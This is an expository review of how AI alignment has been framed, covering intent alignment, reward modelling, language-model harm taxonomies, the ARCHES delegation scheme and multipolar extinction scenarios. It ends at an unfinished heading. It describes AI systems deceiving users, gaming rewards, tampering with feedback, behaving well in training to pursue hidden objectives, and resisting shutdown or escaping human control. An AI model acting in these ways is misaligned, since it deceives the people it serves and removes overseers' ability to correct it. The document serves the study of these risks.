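# Multi-stakeholder and multipolar accounts of AI alignment, and whether they reconciled its social and agent-centric camps

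## Two ways of stating the alignment problem

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) traces the worry, which is older than the field, through the mathematician Norbert Wiener, writing in 1960, back to Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s. In modern AI systems, the problem arises because engineers rarely write out the behaviour they want. They choose a measurable score or reward, and a training process then searches for behaviour that raises it. That behaviour may not be what they wanted. For example, automatic scores for machine translation are a rough guide to quality, and a program that optimises such a score directly can produce degenerate text.

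Around 2020, researchers were stating the alignment problem in two ways. Agent-centric researchers sought to make a single AI system safe and asked whether it pursued what its user or designer intended. Sociotechnical researchers located harm and safety in the AI system together with its users, institutions and social setting. They asked who deploys a system, on whom, and who gains or loses by it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger proposed sorting alignment problems by how many humans delegate tasks to how many AI systems, which can include conflicts among people as well as faults in machines.

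A principal is a person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in what the system does, including people it does not work for and who may never learn that it exists. Critch and Krueger use "stakeholder" more narrowly, mainly for those who delegate, meaning they give one or more AI systems responsibility for a task. A firm or a government department can count as a single principal if its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. They admit that it is still an open research question when this condition holds.

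### One system, one principal

In 2018, Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and later moved to the Alignment Research Center, proposed defining an AI system as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Researchers at other laboratories adopted this definition. In an interview with Filan (2021), he gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment".

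Christiano's definition of alignment depends on what an AI system is "trying" to do. Under this definition, a system that buys apples because it believes its user likes them is aligned even if the user in fact prefers oranges. It has made a mistake about the world that a devoted human assistant could also make, and that better information would correct. For the same reason, a system can misread an instruction or overlook a side effect out of ignorance and still be aligned. More surprisingly, it can also build a second AI system that turns out to be unaligned, as long as it was trying to help.

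*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) offers an argument for such a narrow definition. It starts with a broader demand, that an agent's behaviour match what a human wants, and divides this into giving the agent the right intention and then making it competent enough to carry that intention out. If researchers manage the first part, any later failures will come from mistakes rather than malice, which might exclude the most damaging behaviour. The alternative is to write down an objective that captures what people want and then optimise for it. An error in the objective is much more dangerous under that approach, because the finished system does whatever the faulty objective rewards.

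The definition is imprecise, as Kenton and colleagues concede. Nobody knew how to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and asking the system would not settle the matter, since its answer might be untrustworthy. People who shared Christiano's fears also disputed what the definition should cover. Wei Dai objected that it excludes some urgent problems from "alignment", such as helping people to understand their own values or protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems, and so suggests that they can wait. Christiano agreed that a definition should not implicitly set priorities, but he kept his because he thought these problems were different enough in kind to need separate discussion and work.

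One reason to start with a single system and a single principal, though the world has many of both, is that even this smaller problem is difficult. A designer has to define and measure what one person wants, and a capable system finds the gaps in the measure. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a program to summarise text, using a learned model of human approval as its reward. After enough training, the program scored highly with the model but poorly with human readers. Even with a correct objective, a system may find it useful to tamper with the feedback it receives. It may also learn a different objective that produces good behaviour in training but bad behaviour in conditions that training never covered. In the worst case, the system behaves well in training as a means to that other objective. These problems may get harder to handle as systems improve,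 since people have less time to notice and intervene.

Leike and colleagues, who belong to the agent-centric camp, proposed training agents by reward modelling. A user gives feedback on what an agent does, a second program learns from that feedback to predict the user's approval, and the predictions serve as the agent's reward in training. The plan assumes that for many tasks people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it. When a task is too complex to judge unaided, the user first trains assistants by the same method, and the assistants help to judge the next agent. Leike and colleagues confine the plan to "aligning a single agent to a single user". They leave out of scope whose preferences an agent should serve and how to trade off different users' preferences, "despite their obvious importance". They claim that, given enough feedback, the method would work under any ethical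 or legal framework, but the philosopher Iason Gabriel has questioned whether the technical task can be separated so cleanly from the moral one. Krueger co-wrote the paper, but two years later he and Critch argued that exclusive attention to this one-to-one case could mislead.

No one has solved it either. As of 2021, researchers had tried the proposals for supervising systems on tasks beyond human judgement only in toy settings, according to Kenton and colleagues. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had joined the start-up Timaeus to found a non-profit called Sequent. Their stated reason was that "alignment is not on track". Founders of a research organisation have an interest in saying so, though they also work on the problem professionally.

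The argument depends mainly, though, on the claim that larger arrangements for making AI safe will fail if the individual systems in them do not try to do what they are told. In the interview with Filan, Christiano compares a misaligned AI system to a bad employee. One bad employee is a nuisance, but he expects machines eventually to do almost all important cognitive work, which would be like having ten bad employees for every human being. People could not easily take the work back, because they would have no comparably efficient way to get it done. By the time they saw that things were going badly, the systems might control the means people would have needed to choose differently. He thinks that by default AI systems would be running most of the militaries that mattered. Still, he usually pictures a quiet failure, in which humanity comes to resemble someone with a fortune on paper who gives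 instructions to subordinates and can never find out why nothing happens.

The argument applies whether power is concentrated or dispersed. In a unipolar world, where one AI-enabled power dominates the rest, the outcome depends on whether that power's systems do what it wants. In a multipolar world, several AI-enabled powers coexist without any of them dominating, and they would need treaties and bargains to live together. Those agreements would achieve little if the AI systems that negotiate and enforce them had aims of their own. Christiano himself says that the transition to a world of very rapid change goes well only if AI systems look out for human interests along the way.

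If Christiano is right about wholesale delegation, intent alignment is necessary for a good outcome, but it is not sufficient, and he never treats it as such. He told Filan that the danger of misalignment makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, which is a great deal but still a minority of the ways humanity might fall short. He also listed wars in a civilisation run largely by AI systems, and a change in what people value once machines do much of the thinking. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, an account of his research programme, describes the political question of how humans avoid a tyranny after very powerful AI arrives as "extremely important", but separates it from the programme's own question of how to keep such systems under their operators' control.

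Critch and Krueger grant that this was a natural place to start. If AI caused human extinction, one could easily say that it had not done what people wanted.

### Harm beyond the model

Researchers in the sociotechnical camp object to the starting point. They draw on safety engineering, where investigators of complex systems learned that checking each component alone misses failures in how components and people interact. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) later stated the principle most plainly: a test can measure how often a model produces false statements, but whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who uses the product and how it labels its output, and whether public knowledge suffers depends on institutions such as fact-checkers.

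The camp's fullest inventory of harms appeared two years earlier. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks from language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. It groups the risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxic speech; leaks of private or dangerous information; misinformation; malicious use; harms from talking with a machine that seems human; and effects on work, access and the environment. It labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated" and illustrates most of them with a short invented dialogue.

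Discriminatory harm comes from a model doing its job well, because a language model is trained to reproduce the patterns in its text, including the prejudices of the people who wrote it. In one experiment that Weidinger and colleagues cite, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of test cases. Weidinger and colleagues would agree with an engineer who called this a flaw in the data, but they add that somebody had the power to choose the data, that some communities hardly appear in it, and that the people a stereotype hurts are often the ones with the knowledge to recognise it. A development team cannot get that knowledge by examining the model more closely.

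An agent-centric researcher could still count stereotyping as a failure to build what the designer wanted. So we can suppose instead that the model has no such flaw and does exactly what its principal asks.

In one of the invented dialogues, a user asks a model to flag any text that criticises the government, and the model complies without malfunctioning. Large-scale analysis of surveillance data used to take millions of human analysts, whereas a language model can learn to sort text accurately from a few examples. Dissenters become easier to find, and people who expect surveillance begin to censor themselves. By Christiano's definition, this model is aligned with the censor. The dissenters are stakeholders but not principals, and every improvement in the model's obedience leaves them worse off.

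Models can harm writers and musicians without anyone acting maliciously. Somebody asks a model for a story or a melody in the style of a living artist, and the result is different enough from the originals to avoid infringing copyright but close enough to replace them. The user is satisfied and the developer has broken no law. One such request hardly matters, but a great many could make original work unprofitable, even though a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single exchange. Weidinger and colleagues point out that cheap substitutes also widen access to creative and educational material, so it is unclear whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

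In 2021 they marked both risks as anticipated, and neither example shows how common or serious such harms would be. The examples only need to be possible to show that perfect obedience to a principal is compatible with serious harm to others.

An agent-centric researcher can answer that this disagreement is only about the word "alignment". On this view, censorship is misuse, lost royalties are a matter for economics, and Christiano never claimed that an aligned system would be harmless. This reply is fair, but it concedes that obedience does not make a system safe. Someone therefore has to study the laws, markets and institutions that determine what obedient systems are used for, which the one-to-one picture leaves out.

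The disagreement also affects how people respond to a harm they have found. Weidinger and colleagues trace risks to several origins, including the choice of training data, the purposes of users and who can afford access. They warn that a risk's origin does not directly determine the remedy, because a measure further downstream may be easier to carry out. Developers can redact private data or change a digital assistant's character on their own, but misinformation also calls for action by policy-makers and civil society. Some applications, including certain surveillance tools, should be judged by whether they would do harm even when they work with high accuracy. If they would, better engineering is no remedy.

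The taxonomy has obvious gaps as a guide to priorities. It does not weigh harms against benefits, it leaves out most harms from training models rather than using them, and it describes the economic effects as hard to forecast. It still lasted as a common reference. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database assembled from many earlier classifications of AI risk, used it as the initial framework, in part because it and its companion papers were among the most cited works in the review.

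### One laboratory, two questions

Both statements of the problem came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. *Alignment of Language Agents* appeared in March 2021 and the taxonomy of harms that December. Zachary Kenton, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving were co-authors on both papers.

Kenton and colleagues write about language agents, systems that act only by producing text. They dispute the assumption, made by some earlier alignment researchers, that such systems could do little damage. Earlier research had mostly imagined machines that act in the physical world, such as cleaning robots. Kenton and colleagues ask how a designer's mistake leads a language agent to behave in ways nobody intended. The mistake may lie in the data, the training process, or a failure to specify what the system should do in unfamiliar situations. They describe four kinds of bad behaviour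 that can follow: deception, manipulation, harmful content, and gaming of the objective, where a system finds a loophole in its reward.

Their definition of deception shows how narrowly they frame the problem. A system deceives a person when the person responds to a signal from it, or to the lack of one, in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if something false were true. Benefit can simply mean a higher score on the system's training objective, so applying the definition does not require settling whether a machine has intentions. The definition covers only the system and the person it deceives. It does not consider whether the company that sells the system profits from the deception, or whether the deception falls mostly on people with few other sources of advice.

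| | Kenton and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can a designer's mistake make a language agent behave in ways nobody intended? | What harms may follow from operating language models, and who bears them? |
| Where harm starts | Data, training process, unfamiliar situations | Data and training, but also users' aims, product design and unequal access |
| Remedies discussed | Learning from human feedback; debate between AI systems before a human judge; tests for harmful output | Better data, product design, limited release, regulation, participation by affected groups |
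| Left to others | Malicious use, unfair distribution of benefits, job loss | Risks from capabilities several years away, and from superintelligence |

Both papers consider a troubled person who turns to a chatbot, but they focus on different problems. Kenton and colleagues report that when a group of doctors tried out GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, it answered a question about suicide by encouraging it. They classify this as harmful content, which can arise by accident when training data does not reflect what the designer wants. Weidinger and colleagues imagine an anxious user who asks for help and a chatbot that claims to be a qualified therapist. They focus on why the user believes it. People tend to trust a product that talks like a person more than they should, and they may then hold the machine responsible instead of the company that made it. Better training might stop the false claim,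 but it would do less about misplaced trust in a chatbot that makes no false claims.

Neither group treats the other's question as a mistake. Kenton and colleagues list malicious use, unequal benefits and job loss as important issues to which their own work is "complementary", and the taxonomy refers readers to Kenton and colleagues for some of the long-term risks it omits. This division of labour is sensible for a laboratory with specialists of both kinds. However, neither paper focuses mainly on what happens when many AI systems, each faithful to its own principal, act on one another.

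### What would count as reconciliation

People who disagree about whether the camps have reconciled may mean different things by the word. Reconciliation could mean a shared vocabulary, in which both camps use words such as "alignment" and "stakeholder" in the same sense. It could mean a shared statement of the problem, which is more demanding because both camps would have to see the censor's obedient model and the system that deceives its own user as cases of the same problem. It could also mean joint research, or agreement on which problems should get researchers and money first.

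None of these guarantees the others, and terms spread most easily. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examined 281 language-technology papers, published between 2022 and 2025, that dealt with the social desirability of AI behaviour. The papers concentrated on technical aspects and safety constraints. Many left unclear whose judgement of desirable behaviour counted, and when annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align a system towards, the most common label was "underspecified". "Sociotechnical alignment" had become the name for a body of work without leading that work to take up the sociotechnical camp's questions.

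Shared problems need not lead to shared work either. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and research problems. They doubt that the first two are always desirable, since independent groups may discover more by working separately. They studied 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, two fields that overlap with the agent-centric and sociotechnical camps but don't match them exactly. Papers in both fields raised concerns about transparency and weak governance, yet 95.4 per cent of the papers fell into a category that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement. A language model scored the papers and gave the lowest engagement score to any that never addressed the other field, so much of that figure may reflect papers that simply didn't mention the other field, rather than a refusal to engage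 with it.

Agreement on priorities is the most demanding of the four, because researchers can describe the problems the same way, and even write papers together, but still disagree about how to spend the next grant. In 2021, DeepMind had joint research in the sense that some of the same people worked on both questions. It also had two statements of the problem, and neither paper ranks one above the other.

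## Classifying alignment by the number of humans and AI systems

In 2018 Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a course on the safety of advanced AI and noticed that his students were equivocating about which kind of situation they meant. He began to label situations by the number of humans and AI systems in them, as he recalls in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Two years later, he and David Krueger, then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, used the labels to organize their paper *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*.

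The report describes 29 directions of technical research that could help prevent human extinction. Critch and Krueger do not try to show that AI is likely to cause extinction, and they do not rank the directions. They wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in that possibility and wanted to start thinking about the technical problems it might raise. They also compared their report with five research agendas that other groups published between 2014 and 2018. Four of these, including the reward-modelling plan by Leike and colleagues, did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders. The fifth, by Stuart Russell and colleagues, touches on the subject in its section on law and ethics.

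### Delegation and its four kinds

Critch and Krueger organise the report around delegation because they found "alignment" hard to apply beyond one machine and one person. It is fairly clear what it means for one AI system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means for a system to be aligned with several people who disagree. With several systems, calling the group aligned could mean that each system serves its own owner or that their combined behaviour is acceptable. "Delegation" keeps its meaning as the number of people or systems grows. The word also presents people as the ones who act and stay accountable, so the scheme works whether or not a machine has anything like goals.

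The label for each kind of delegation gives the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. An imaginary hospital illustrates how the kinds differ.

Suppose the head of the emergency department delegates triage (deciding which patients to see first) to one AI system. This is single/single delegation, and it raises the problem that agent-centric researchers study. The system should put patients in the order she would choose if she had time to examine them all. If she tells it to shorten the average wait, it may put patients with sprained wrists first because staff can treat them quickly, and leave a patient with a complicated illness until last.

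The hospital then adds systems to assign beds, schedule nurses and direct ambulances, all for the same person. This is single/multi delegation, and the systems can now interfere with each other. When a ward is empty, the scheduling system sends its nurses home while the triage system fills it with heart patients. Each system has worked as intended. Somebody has to divide responsibilities among the systems and decide what information they should share, which can't be done by improving each system's instructions separately.

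Suppose instead that the hospital has only the triage system, but that its doctors, its finance office and the regional health authority share control of it. Under multi/single delegation, no other AI system can interfere, but the people may disagree about facts, such as whether a new blood test predicts strokes, or about values, such as whether a child should go ahead of an older patient who is slightly more ill. More evidence may settle the disagreements about facts. Methods exist for combining people's preferences, but the people first have to accept one, and the system needs a way to operate until they do.

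If each hospital in a city runs its own triage and ambulance systems on behalf of its own management, the delegation is multi/multi. When one hospital is nearly full, its system sends ambulances to a neighbour, and the neighbour's system, also nearly full, sends them on. Patients lose time in traffic even though every system does what its hospital asked. No person or committee has authority over the whole arrangement. To find out why the ambulances keep coming, a hospital would have to examine a system that belongs to another hospital. Critch and Krueger ask how one stakeholder could do that while respecting another's privacy.

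### Comprehension, instruction and control

ARCHES bases successful delegation on three human abilities, regardless of how many humans and AI systems are involved. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, whether through code, training data or ordinary speech. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by shutting the system down or dismantling it. Critch and Krueger treat shutdown separately from other instructions because its purpose is to override them, though one could argue that it is just another instruction.

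In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch explains the difference between comprehension, instruction and control using a manager, Alice, who delegates to an employee, Bob. In comprehension, information passes from Bob to Alice, and in instruction it passes from Alice to Bob. Alice needs control if communication has gone wrong and she has to take the job back.

Four kinds of delegation and three abilities make twelve combinations. In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the report, Rohin Shah describes them as three axes: one human or several, one AI system or several, and which of the three abilities the research would improve. The 29 directions fall into the combinations as follows.

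| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 directions, including transparency and well-calibrated confidence | 3, including learning a person's preferences | 4, including safe shutdown and handover |
| Single/multi | 4, including readable messages between machines | 4, including hierarchies with human overseers at each level | None |
| Multi/single | 1: privacy for the committee that oversees a system | 3, including resolving disagreements about plans | 1: shared control over whether a system runs |
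| Multi/multi | 1: criteria for when a developer needs outside oversight | 1: learning the terms of a social contract | 2: security against unsafe modification, and stable roles for humans among machines |

The research becomes less familiar further down the table. Well-calibrated confidence is an ordinary goal of machine learning. If the triage system reports for each of a hundred patients that it is 90 per cent sure they can safely wait, about ten of them should turn out to need help sooner, and the staff can plan for that. Committee privacy matters because a member of the hospital's oversight committee who suspects that the system is dangerous may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system could learn of the proposal and make shutdown harder. Critch and Krueger suggest adapting techniques that stop a program from discriminating by race or sex, so that the committee's private discussions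 would not affect the system's behaviour even if they leaked. They also warn that the committee might then never notice the leak.

The multi/multi directions are closer to regulation and economics. One is to work out the level of computing power or other capacity above which outsiders should inspect a developer's work, much as some American farm rules apply only above a certain level of production or fuel storage. Regulators would have to expect many developers to stay just below the threshold. Another is to find economic roles in which nobody would gain by replacing a person with a machine.

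The cell for one person controlling many systems is empty because Critch and Krueger could describe the problem but had no research direction to offer. In their medical example, one doctor can safely take a sick day, but all the doctors in a hospital cannot do so at once. Similarly, a shutdown procedure that is safe for each system may be unsafe for all of them together. A partial shutdown can be even worse. If the triage system stops but the ambulance system does not, patients keep arriving at a department that can no longer sort them. Critch and Krueger leave the next steps to "the reader and future researchers".

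Twelve of the 29 directions concern single/single delegation and only four concern multi/multi, which is odd for a report that warns against too much attention to the one-to-one case. The imbalance is partly because a direction that would help in several cells appears only in the earliest one. The directions also had to come from existing research, and most technical work on catastrophic risk had focused on one system and one person. The totals are therefore weak evidence of where Critch and Krueger thought the need was greatest.

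### Alignment as one case of four

Intent alignment as Christiano defined it and the reward-modelling plan both belong to the single/single row of this scheme. Critch and Krueger call the alignment problem "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent systems into society, and they think more complex arrangements are very unlikely to go well if nobody solves it. They also expect discoveries about one person and one system to help with one person and many systems, or many people and one system, and discoveries about those cases to help with many of both. For example, methods for inspecting a single neural network might later help people read the messages that pass between two networks.

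The same discoveries can do harm once companies put them into products. Suppose a breakthrough lets a powerful system serve one customer reliably, and several companies release such systems for different customers. This immediately creates a multi/multi situation, although the designers planned for only one customer and one machine. Critch and Krueger therefore separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Knowledge about one-to-one delegation helps researchers study the harder cases, but early release can create those cases before anyone understands them.

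Critch states this more strongly in the Future of Life Institute interview. He argues that a company can't ship a very powerful system that it cannot direct, so solving one-to-one alignment will take such systems out of the laboratory and into the economy. Alignment researchers had long warned that work on AI's capabilities was outrunning work on alignment, and he gives them the same warning about their own field. He accepts that one can reasonably study single/single delegation as a building material, as a builder might study clay before deciding whether to make a house of it. But he thinks work on many stakeholders has to start before single/single delegation is solved.

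His argument assumes that companies wait for alignment to work well before they sell. But a system that follows instructions most of the time may be good enough to sell, and the multi/multi situation would then arrive before the one-to-one problem is solved. In that case, better one-to-one research might do more to make existing products safer than to bring new ones forward, but studying many people and many systems would be more urgent than he suggests, because that situation would already exist.

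### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis holds that soon after somebody learns to delegate effectively to a single powerful AI system, other people are likely to have incentives to share control of it, and its creators or other institutions are likely to have incentives to reproduce its capabilities. If so, building one powerful system for one careful owner might avoid the harder cases at first, but the arrangement would probably not last.

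They describe four ways this could happen, and the hospital's triage system could go through all of them. First, outsiders may seek control of a system because of its potential impact, as the health authority might once it realised that triage affects every hospital in the region. Second, the creators may disagree. They may have started without settling how to use the system, perhaps because they doubted it would work, and their differences come out only when the stakes are high. Third, copies may be sold, because other hospitals would pay for a system that works in one. Fourth, rival developers who have seen what the system can do have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own. The first two pathways increase the number of people with a say over one system, and the other two increase the number of systems as well.

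The thesis is about incentives, so laws, secrecy or high costs could delay any of these steps. A more drastic counterexample is that the first owner might use the system to prevent anyone else from building another. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this is logically valid but politically and socially "crazy". He argued that people who announce a plan to take over the world and then save it will alienate those whose help they need. If ten laboratories were working on such a plan, he would worry that one would wrongly believe it had found a safe way to carry it out. He also expects that any organisation large enough to win a race to powerful AI would contain people who objected to using it that way.

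These are good reasons not to attempt a takeover, but they do not show that nobody will. Critch concedes that if states militarise AI, control of it could become highly centralised, and he calls avoiding this "a big if". The thesis is more convincing as an account of commercial technology than as a universal rule.

### Whether to prepare early

Even if powerful AI systems are bound to multiply, technical researchers may not need to start work on the consequences now. ARCHES describes an optimistic view in which people with good single/single systems could use diplomacy, law and custom to coordinate how they use them, without any new multi/multi technology. Critch and Krueger support this view with the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. By their count, governments signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage.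 They also mention the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy that created and governs some of the internet's basic protocols through "rough consensus and running code".

Critch and Krueger support the pessimistic view with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing investors' automated trading systems interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in financial market history. AI systems with a broader range of action could surprise people in the same way, with larger effects. A much worse precedent is the First World War, in which military leaders' tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun and mustard gas. Critch and Krueger also imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than before. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but if the industries that sped up most were also the most polluting,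 the environment could collapse quickly. A sudden shift in power could also tempt many groups to seize it by force.

The danger in question is an accident that is both fast and irreversible, which would leave people no chance to learn from it, as Critch and Krueger observe about extinction. None of these examples is quite like that. CFCs did their damage slowly enough for scientists to notice it and for governments to negotiate, and the 14 years involved, though short for diplomacy, would be a long time in software. The flash crash was fast, but an exchange can halt trading and reopen the next day.

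They don't predict which view is right. Instead, they make a value judgement they call multi/multi preparedness: it is wise to work out the technical problems and possible solutions before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. They consider pessimism most useful when it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Their case for preparing does not depend on the pessimists being right. If the optimists are right, researchers will have spent some effort on solutions that politics could have supplied, but if the pessimists are right and nobody has prepared, the loss could be permanent.

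But the effort also has risks, which the report, unusually, lists for every research direction. Research into how AI systems coordinate could produce machines that cooperate well with each other but leave humans out, giving people less economic influence than before. The argument for starting early is therefore strongest for methods that include a human among the parties that have to cooperate. In 2020, Critch and Krueger found that existing methods for training groups of machines to coordinate were not particularly suitable for this.

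### What counts as one

The scheme depends on knowing how many humans and how many AI systems there are, which is often hard to say.

If the multiplicity thesis is right, an institution whose members agree well enough to count as one human may not stay that way. The founders of a company may agree about everything until their system turns out to be powerful, and then split over what to do with it, so the company is least reliably "one human" when its system matters most. Critch and Krueger note that even when a committee speaks through a delegate, a system may still have to model the committee, including which members have more authority, to understand what the delegate means.

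It may be more useful to count stakeholders separately for each task. If the right response to an instruction depends on who in the hospital gave it, the hospital is more than one stakeholder for that task. Doctors and accountants may agree that chest pain should be treated before a sprained wrist, but disagree about whether to turn away a patient who cannot pay. Treating even one person as a single stakeholder is somewhat simplified, since Critch and Krueger describe individual preferences as ill-defined and changeable.

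Suppose a developer trains a chatbot, a hospital chain buys access to it and writes its standing instructions, and a patient asks it about a headache. The hospital chain wants the chatbot to recommend its own clinics, the patient wants the best advice available, and the developer has forbidden it to make diagnoses. ARCHES does not discuss this case, but it discusses a similar one, in which two self-driving cars meet. Critch and Krueger count at least four agents there, the cars and their passengers, and add that each car implicitly serves many other people and institutions. They also suggest that an AI system might owe something to the engineers who designed it and the public that tolerated its creation, as well as to the customer who bought it. By this reasoning, the developer, the hospital chain and the patient are all principals of the chatbot.

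An arrangement with several parties can also be treated as a series of single delegations. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagines OpenAI selling Microsoft a service that summarises thousands of customer emails, so that Microsoft's programmers can decide what to work on next. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI for the summary and Microsoft for what it provides, and nobody is responsible for the whole. Critch thinks of delegation as a step that people repeat, so that society can try to get each step right. This description helps to trace a mistake to whoever made it, but it is less helpful when a hospital and a patient want different things from the same chatbot reply. The developer can rank its own limits above the hospital's instructions, and the hospital's instructions above the patient's requests. The chatbot then has a rule to follow, but this is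 one answer to a multi/single problem, and the patient had no part in choosing it.

Counting AI systems is no easier. Critch and Krueger count them by what they call operational separation, treating a system as a unit with fast connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators and relatively slow connections to other units. If a thousand hospitals each ran a copy of the same triage model on a separate computer, there would be a thousand systems by this test. Separation is a matter of degree, so the copies would become more like a single system as the links between them grew faster.

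For other purposes, the copies behave more like one system. If the model underrates a certain symptom, it will do so in all thousand hospitals, and asking a second copy to check the first won't catch the mistake. Critch and Krueger discuss a related possibility, that an AI system might take into account that it has copies. They compare it to a voter who is tempted to stay home because his candidate looks sure to win, then wonders whether thousands of others are reasoning the same way. A decision procedure running on many machines could likewise weigh the effect of every copy making the same choice. The copies might then follow a policy that suited the whole group without communicating. If the copies differed slightly, it would be unclear whether they could still do this, and the report suggests that identity between systems may be a matter of degree.

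The number of systems therefore depends on what one wants to know. An engineer who has to shut the model down must deal with a thousand machines, while one looking for the cause of a misdiagnosis should probably think of one model. Critch and Krueger accept that both views can be useful, but warn against treating a group of separate units as a single agent merely because it is simpler, since that would hide the work of dividing tasks among the units and deciding how much freedom each should have. However the systems are counted, it takes experiments to learn how real groups of them behave.

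The four kinds of delegation are thus more useful for raising questions than for strict classification. The same hospital can fall under several of them, and asking why often reveals a problem that the phrase "the user's intentions" had hidden, such as the patient's lack of influence over the chatbot's rules.

### Misalignment as extinction

It is hard to say what would make a whole society's AI systems aligned if people disagree about what a good outcome is. Critch and Krueger avoid this difficulty by defining only the most extreme form of failure. They call AI technology prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse it even if they all agreed to. AI could be prepotent without being superintelligent, or better than people at almost everything. The ability to copy itself very fast might be enough, as a virus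 can kill a far more intelligent host. A self-sustaining economy of automated companies could also qualify, so prepotent AI need not be a single machine. Critch and Krueger count prepotent AI as misaligned if it would leave conditions in which the human species could not survive.

Critch and Krueger chose extinction because it is relatively concrete and because almost everyone agrees it would be bad, including stakeholders who could never settle on a common goal. They also think survival would be difficult to secure. Humans need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so most large changes to the planet would kill them. An unstoppable technology that nobody had carefully designed to preserve those conditions would probably destroy humanity.

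In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah welcomed the separation of survival from the broader question of what benefits people, but he found this argument about human fragility "a bit tricky". He reasoned that a generally intelligent AI system could easily keep humans alive if it aimed to, just as people could easily preserve the habitats of deer if they wanted to. The outcome therefore depends on which kinds of AI system people build. If the systems try to do what humanity wants, the outcome is probably fine. If there are many systems, serving users who are in conflict with one another, their combined effect looks more "random" and more likely to be one that humans could not survive. His objection weakens the fragility argument in the case of a single well-intentioned system, but it makes the number of systems, and the conflicts among their users, more important.

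Because Critch and Krueger restrict their scope to extinction, they set aside most present-day harms and futures in which humans survive but do not flourish. They also do not explicitly address new weapons that people might develop with AI's help. They say that these omissions are not a judgement of importance. They expect some of the omitted subjects to matter for survival later, because questions of fairness and accountability could become questions of public safety once AI systems have more power. Still, the obedient censorship model from Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy would not count as misaligned under Critch and Krueger's definition, no matter how many people it silenced.

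The counting scheme also covers harms short of extinction. In the city where hospitals send ambulances back and forth, patients may die, but humanity is not at risk of extinction, so the report's definition of misalignment does not apply. Its description of multi/multi delegation still does, and Critch and Krueger invite readers to judge how far their arguments extend to such harms.

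## Catastrophe without a single misaligned agent

A sceptic could fairly ask how delegation among many people and many systems would lead from hospitals passing ambulances back and forth to human extinction. Critch urged more research on such arrangements in a November 2020 essay, but he gave no concrete extinction scenarios. He supplied several on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who has written on the political economy of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by trial and error), helped him with the central concept.

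In each story, AI technology leads to human extinction, but no single person, company or machine is the cause. Critch expected some readers to dismiss a problem that came without a solution, so he pointed out that bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. He also said he thought these problems were tractable.

### The walk to the restaurant

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among many agents that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and she hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead the way at different times and the group still arrives.

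Talking the whole group of walkers out of going to the restaurant may be easier than keeping just one of them away. Similarly, Critch suspects that correcting or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not stop some routes to extinction, and might even be harder than changing the arrangement that connects all the companies.

The example is imperfect because the walkers all want dinner, whereas nobody in Critch's stories wants humanity to die out. People want profits or protection from attack, and the process leads to extinction.

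Gilbert, writing as tkgilbert, explained "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles, such as producer and consumer. He would try to understand why a market went wrong by asking whether it had monopolies, unions and independent regulators before asking what any particular firm did. He thought the most likely route to a multipolar catastrophe was market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Critch's concept is broader because it also covers wars.

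Critch sketches how the process itself could be called an agent, but decides against it because he thinks it would confuse more than it explained. A reader trained in agent-centric alignment might start looking for the goals of "the market", when the point of the concept is that a process can be harmful without having goals.

### The Production Web

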